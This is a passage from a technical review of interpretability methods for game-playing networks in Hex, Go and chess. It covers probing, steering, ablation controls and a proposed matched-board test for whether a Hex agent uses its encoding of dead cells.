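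Concepts with a higher encoding strength tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three concepts did better than this relationship predicted: most of all the opponent's threats, but also the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king. The safety of the player's own king was only slightly above the prediction, and steering with it helped only in the last layers. This is evidence that how the network evaluates risk matters, not just how much it favors captures and checks.

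The 129 lost puzzles are about 1.5 percent of those the network had solved. Steering at layer 2 on the vulnerability of the opponent's king gave an almost equal solve rate, 92.1 percent, but lost 186 previously solved puzzles. The losses could be greater in ordinary games, since puzzles contain unusually many winning sacrifices and a player who neglects the opponent's threats will often lose. Reading the move from the next-to-last layer shows a similar trade-off. This gave the correct first move in 43.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 76.7 percent of a set that the full network had solved completely.

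### Are dead cells in Hex the same kind of failure?

In both the forgotten chess puzzles and the Hex agent's moves into dead cells, researchers could read relevant information from the network, but the agent still played a bad or useless move. The chess evidence is much stronger because the logit lens recovers the correct move itself, and interventions show that look-ahead contributed to that move and that steering can restore it. The Hex probes do not identify the cell that the agent should avoid.

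The training incentives also differ. Training gives the Hex agent no incentive to avoid a wasted move in a decided position, which can explain many of its wasted moves. The chess study checked whether the same was true of the forgotten puzzles by running the search that produces Leela's training data on each one. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move, so the loss would have pushed the network toward that move if the positions had occurred in training. A lack of incentive therefore can't explain these chess mistakes.

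Search has a different effect in the two games as well. A deeper search would give the Hex agent no reason to avoid dead cells when every move still wins. In chess, search corrected most of the policy network's mistakes:

| Search nodes | Forgotten puzzles with the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The first row is zero by definition because, with one node, the engine plays the policy network's top move. The rest of the table shows that the agent does not always repeat the network's errors. KataGo's errors about circular groups are harder to correct because its value network misjudges these groups too. In the chess puzzles, the chess engine's value network usually rated the position as winning after the correct move.

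Unlike the Hex agent, Leela Chess Zero also has an incentive to win quickly. A third output of its network predicts how many moves remain, and its search can add a small bonus for shorter wins. The developers used this bonus when they generated the network's training games. Adding the same bonus to a Hex agent and repeating the dead-cell test would show how much of the 25 percent failure rate comes from lacking this incentive.

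In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated one attention head in Maia-3, a chess network with 5 million parameters, and found that the head suppresses "aimless" knight moves. An aimless move in chess usually worsens the player's position, so a network has more reason to learn to avoid it than to avoid playing in a dead cell in a won game of Hex.

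### The studies side by side

None of the Hex or Go studies below combines a probe, a behavioral test and an intervention. Both studies of Leela Chess Zero combine all three, though Jenner and colleagues used the puzzles mainly to select positions the network could solve. "Off" in the search column means the researchers examined the network without search.

| Study | Network | Concepts | Probe | Behavioral test | Intervention | Search | Where encoding and use diverged |
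|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues | Hex, fully connected | Nine templates | Linear, with scrambled boards as a control | Forced positions; self-play for dead and captured cells | None | On and off | Dead and captured cells, though indifference may explain it |
| Tomlin and colleagues | Go, ELF OpenGo and an imitation network | Four patterns, 30 terms | Linear | None | None | Off | Not tested |
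| Tian and colleagues | Go, ELF OpenGo | Ladders | None | Decisive ladder positions | None | On | Not tested |
| Du | Go, Leela Zero | Ladder breakers | None | 50 pairs of boards | Activation and path patching | Off | No gap found on these boards |
| Wang and colleagues | Go, KataGo | Circular groups | None; compared activations directly | Games against an attacker | None | On and off | Possibly: activations differ for closed rings, but KataGo leaves them undefended |
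| McGrath and colleagues | Chess, AlphaZero | Stockfish terms and 116 others | Sparse linear | None for single concepts; opening choices and expert review | None | Off for probes | Not tested |
| Jenner and colleagues | Chess, Leela Chess Zero | The player's later moves | Bilinear | Puzzles that the network solves | Patching and ablation | Off | Excluded by the choice of puzzles |
| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* | Chess, Leela Chess Zero | Later moves; Stockfish terms for steering | Bilinear | Solved and forgotten puzzles | Patching, ablation and steering | On and off | Correct moves in earlier layers that the final output drops |
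| Lomasov and colleagues | Chess, transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations | Six strategic themes | Three types | None | None | Off | Not tested |

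## How can a study tell an unused concept from a badly measured one?

The Hex agent filled dead or captured cells in about a quarter of its tests, although probes could detect both patterns. Either the agent ignores information that its network encodes, or at least one of the tests measured the wrong thing. Any study that pairs a probe with a behavioral test faces this problem. The two tests can combine in four ways, and each combination has an obvious explanation and several rivals:

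| Probe | Agent | Obvious explanation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the concept | Passes | The network encodes the concept and uses it | The probe reads something correlated, such as who is winning; search or a more general rule finds the move |
| Reads the concept | Fails | The network encodes the concept but does not use it | The signal is too weak or vague to guide a move; failing costs the agent nothing; the boards look unlike its own games |
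| Misses the concept | Passes | The agent manages without the concept | The network encodes it in a form or layer that the probe does not cover; the network tracks a different version from the label |
| Misses the concept | Fails | The agent lacks the concept | A bad label or strange boards spoiled both tests; the probe had too few examples |

Researchers have developed checks for many of these rivals, mostly by studying language models.

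### Checking what the probe reads

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can reverse the ranking of two layers. In the language model ELMo, their linear probe for parts of speech was 0.6 percentage points less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, but 5.4 points more selective. Lovering and colleagues ranked the Hex layers by accuracy alone, so ranking them by selectivity might change the finding that long-term concepts are clearest in the middle layers.

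A control is most useful when it accounts for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in activations from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation came. As a control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

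In Hex, a probe could take a similar shortcut by predicting whether a cell is dead or live from its location alone. To test for this, researchers could shuffle the labels "dead" and "live" among boards that have the tested cell in the same place. A probe would have to use more than the cell's location to score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

A probe's score also depends on the positions used to fit and test it. Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960 positions to check whether they could still detect concepts outside the standard patterns of chess. A Hex study could make a similar check by fitting probes to generated boards and testing them on positions from the agent's own games.

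### Does a high score mean the concept matters?

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) compared probe accuracy with a direct measure of each concept's importance. They changed the data used to train the chess network, but not the data used to fit the probes. They trained one copy of Stockfish's network on all the positions and six others on data that left out the positions containing one concept. One of the six, for example, never saw a position in which only one player had a pair of bishops. Each of the six then played 9,000 games against the network trained on all the positions.

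The network that had never seen a queen advantage was 31.6 rating points weaker. The loss was 21.7 points for the bishop pair and 10.0 for the knight pair. For an invented concept, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, the loss was 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Probe accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the rating loss was about twice as large for the bishop pair.

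Across the six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated with importance at 0.69. With so few concepts, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the data do not rule out zero correlation. Pálsson and Björnsson predicted importance better by probing each restricted network and measuring how far accuracy fell. That drop correlated with importance at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural network probes. Leaving out positions may have removed other useful information, so the loss of strength is also an imperfect measure of a concept's importance.

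They also showed how a linear probe can miss a concept. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe got worse at telling from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen, although the rebuilt board still showed this. A neural network probe did not have this problem. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not use a concept.

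### Probes that find the wrong direction

A probe can score well and still find a direction that the network does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with ordinary least squares, a standard way to fit a linear probe. If the activations vary independently along several directions, the probe's weight on each one is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the concept and the activations along that direction, σ² is the variance of those activations, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ is 0.

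Suppose a researcher has 2,000 boards and a label with a variance of 1. One direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the label, so its weight is 0.25. Another direction is unrelated to the concept and has a variance of only 0.0001. Chance will typically give it a covariance of about 0.0002 with the label, so its weight is about 2, eight times that of the useful direction. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.002.

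Emneby and colleagues tested this in the language model Llama-2-7B, using probes for a person's year of birth. The unpenalized probe accounted for 93 percent of the variation in birth years, and the penalized probe for 75 percent. Some of that advantage was probably overfitting, since they fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts. They then copied one person's value along the probe's direction into a prompt about someone else, which should have moved the model's predicted decade of birth to match. The typical error was 3.7 decades with the unpenalized probe, the same as with no intervention, and 2.7 decades with the penalized probe.

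Anyone who tested only the unpenalized direction could have wrongly concluded that the model ignores this information. A linear probe on the main Hex network fits 512 weights to about 2,000 boards, so fitting it without a penalty could lead to the same mistake. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes the intervention work best. Researchers who do this need fresh boards for the final test, because they have selected the direction for its effect.

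Weak probes cause a similar problem. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating a direction associated with changing answers in each of three language models. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold for probe scores, but selectivity for dead cells in Hex was also fairly low. If ablating a weak dead-cell direction changed nothing, the network might still use a clearer signal that the probe had missed.

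### Removing a direction

To remove a probe's direction w from the activations h, a researcher computes

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25, so h′ = (2, 1) − (10/25) × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The product w·h′ is now zero, as it is for every board, so the probe's output is the same whether or not the concept is present. If the agent relies on this signal, it should play worse in positions where the concept matters.

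Almost any change to an agent's activations could make it play worse. To control for this kind of effect, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) compared removing a concept's directions with removing the same number of random directions. It also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained the final stage to see whether the labels alone restored performance.

They applied this to the language model BERT. Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information did not hurt BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7 percent.

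Removing one direction may not be enough, because a new probe can often find the concept along another. Elazar and colleagues kept fitting probes and removing directions until no linear probe worked, which can destroy much more than the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares this procedure with two more precise methods. The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy after information about detailed parts of speech was removed. Accuracy was 94.1 percent before the removal.

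| Method | Removals | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probing | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With repeated probing, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept, so the fall to 14.6 percent is not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Mean projection and LEACE do provide that evidence. Mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average activations of one class to the average of the rest, which is a single direction for a yes-or-no concept such as a dead cell. LEACE is harder to compute but guarantees that no linear probe can recover the concept from the edited activations.

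Random directions can also be too easy a control. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction accounts on average for 1/512 of the activation vector's squared length, so removing it barely changes anything. A fairer control would change the activations as much as removing the tested concept does, or remove an irrelevant concept that is equally easy to probe.

### Backup signals and damage

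If an ablation has no effect, the network may have a second copy of the signal, or a later layer may reconstruct the concept from what remains. A researcher can check for this by fitting new probes after the ablation, at the same layer and every later one. If these probes can still detect the concept, the network may still be using it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups often have a simpler explanation. They found components in language models that constantly counteract a main signal in proportion to its strength. If one component adds 10 to Black's evaluation and such a counterweight subtracts 4 in response, removing the first component also removes that subtraction, so the evaluation falls by 6 instead of 10. Another component seems to have made up for part of the loss, although none has taken over the removed component's work.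 Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 52 were counterweights of this kind.

An ablation can also have an effect for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation is 5 on a board with a bridge and 3 on a matched board without one. Setting it to 0 does not simulate the absence of a bridge, because the right value for that is 3. Ahmad and colleagues measure such changes on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value from the matched input:

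λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two values, v is the new value and Δ is the matched value minus the normal one. Setting the activation to 0 gives λ = 2(4 − 0) / (3 − 5) = −4, far outside the range of values for the two boards. If the agent then plays badly, it may be reacting to an activation it never normally has rather than to the loss of the bridge.

A very flexible intervention can appear to succeed on almost any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed arbitrarily complex mappings between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm, and obtained perfect intervention scores even on language models with random weights. Researchers can guard against this by using simple, linear interventions and checking that the same method fails on an untrained network.

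### When edits fail in a chess transformer

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (January 2026) shows several of these problems in one network, a 12-layer transformer that learned to predict the next move in 94 million online chess games. The network receives a list of moves rather than a board, and it doesn't search or learn from self-play. Probes can read from its activations which piece stands on each square.

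The researchers tried to make the network treat a piece as missing. They chose the piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece, and measured the share of probability on moves that would be legal without it. With no edit, this share was 41.0 percent, because the network gave most of the remaining probability to moving that piece. Edits with linear probes raised the share to 88.8 percent.

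Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of learned features, reached only about 41 percent. That is almost the same as the result with no edit, although the study's summary presents it as a success rate. Since the linear edits worked, the sparse autoencoder edits failed because of the method, not because the network doesn't use information about the piece.

The network's top choice stayed the same only 0.05 percent of the time with the probe's direction, compared with 98.75 percent with random vectors of the same length, so the size of the edit does not explain the effect.

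The researchers also tried adding activations from about three turns later in the game. The share of probability on moves legal on the current board fell from 99.7 to 55.0 percent, and the share on moves legal on the later board was only 62.0 percent. The edit damaged the network's play without moving it cleanly to the later position. If the researchers had measured only whether the output changed, they could have mistaken this for a success. They call the edit a patch, but ordinary activation patching replaces the old activations instead of adding to them, so the result is not evidence against that method.

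Probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best at layers 3 to 7 and less well after that. The study suggests that the network has already used the information by the later layers.

Even the 88.8 percent is not conclusive. An edit that only stopped the network from moving that piece would also score well, since most of the network's other moves would still be legal. A stricter test would check whether the edit makes the network more likely to choose moves that become legal only when the piece is gone.

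### Changing one stone

A behavioral test can also use matched positions. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 Go positions in which a certain move is atari, meaning it threatens to capture a group. They then shifted one stone in a copy of each position so that the same move was no longer atari. KataGo gave the move an average win rate of 48.0 percent in the original positions and 4.6 percent in the altered ones.

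Their fine-tuned version of LoGos labeled the move correctly in both positions in 14.6 percent of pairs. LoGos is a language model, not an AlphaZero-style agent, and its labels are text that it writes, not readings of its activations. Only the design of the test carries over to Hex. The full results show what the pairs add:

| Label in the original (atari) | Label in the altered copy (not atari) | Share of pairs |
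|---|---|---|
| Atari | Not atari | 14.6% |
| Atari | Atari | 58.1% |
| Not atari | Not atari | 25.8% |
| Not atari | Atari | 1.5% |

If Chen and colleagues had used only the original positions, LoGos would have scored 72.7 percent, but it scored 40.4 percent on the altered ones. It labelled both positions correctly in 14.6 percent of pairs, which looks worse than the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each label. However, LoGos gave both positions the same label in 83.9 percent of pairs. When its label did change, it changed in the right direction 91 percent of the time. LoGos therefore has some information about the stone that matters but rarely changes its answer because of it.

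### A better test for dead cells

Matched boards could also help show whether a Hex agent uses information about dead cells. It is Black's turn on both boards below, and Black owns the top and bottom edges:

```
        a   b   c   d   e
  1     .   B   .   B   .
  2       .   W   W   B   .
  3         W   .   .   W   W
  4           .   B   .   .   .
  5             .   B   .   .   .
```

        a   b   c   d   e
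  1     .   B   .   B   .
  2       .   B   W   W   .
  3         W   .   .   W   W
  4           .   B   .   .   .
  5             .   B   .   .   .
```

The boards have stones on the same cells, but the stones on b2 and d2 have swapped colors. On the upper board, Black wins with c3, which joins d2 to b4. The cell b3 is dead because the three white stones around it are already connected, and its two empty neighbors both touch the black stone on b4. If Black fills b3, White wins with c3. On the lower board, b3 wins and c3 is dead. An agent that always prefers one of these cells will fail on one of the boards, so an agent should pass a pair only if it plays correctly on both boards.

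These boards only illustrate the idea. The next move decides the game, so every other empty cell is dead too and even a small search finds the win. A full test would need larger boards with the win several moves away:

1. Take positions with a dead cell from the agent's own 9-by-9 games. Use a solver to keep only undecided positions, in which the player to move can win but loses after filling the dead cell.
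2. Make a matched board for each position by moving or swapping as few stones as possible, so that the same cell is live and filling it wins. Vary the location and colors, so that a probe cannot succeed by reading one particular stone.
3. Score the policy network alone, then the full agent with search. Count moves into the dead cell separately from other losing moves, because an agent can miss the win for unrelated reasons.
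4. Repeat the test in decided positions.
5. On the same boards, fit a probe that predicts whether the particular cell is dead, not just whether the board contains a dead cell. Compare it with shuffled labels and an untrained network.
6. Remove the probe's direction and measure the change in the policy network's probability for the cell. Compare this with removing random directions that change the activations by the same amount. Then remove the probe's direction at every evaluation in the search to test the full agent.

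If the network uses the signal to avoid dead cells, removing the signal should make the policy network more likely to fill the cell in positions where it is dead. The removal should have little effect in positions where the cell is live, or on unrelated skills such as defending a bridge.

If the agent already fills dead cells in undecided positions, removing the signal may change little. Researchers should then strengthen the signal, within its normal range, and see whether the agent stops filling them. If it does, the later layers can respond to the signal, and the original signal was probably too weak.

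These results would distinguish between the main explanations for the published failures. An agent that fills dead cells only in decided positions is indifferent to them. If it also fills them in undecided positions and no well-controlled probe can identify the dead cell, the network probably encodes the concept poorly. If such a probe can identify the cell and the agent fills it anyway, the evidence that the concept is unused is much stronger.

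### How many boards are enough?

For a pass rate p measured on n independent boards, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 75 percent pass rate has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points on 100 boards and about 5 on 300. Lovering and colleagues used 100 boards with each of three seeds, so the 5-point margin applies to each concept only if all 300 boards were independent. Rotated copies of a position should not count as new boards.

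The proposed test would need more boards because it examines single moves instead of whole games. At the earlier estimate of one wasted move in 140, the agent would fill the dead cell on only about two of 300 boards. Even if it never filled it on those 300 boards, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If it never did so on 3,000 boards, the upper limit would be about 0.1 percent. Recording the policy network's probability for the dead cell, as well as its top choice, would give more information per board.

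The agent's computing time should not be a serious obstacle. Lovering and colleagues' tests of dead and captured cells took about 35 minutes in total for the main agent, although checking positions with a solver would add to this. Testing more boards would not reduce the uncertainty from studying a single training run, so researchers would also have to train several agents from different random starts.
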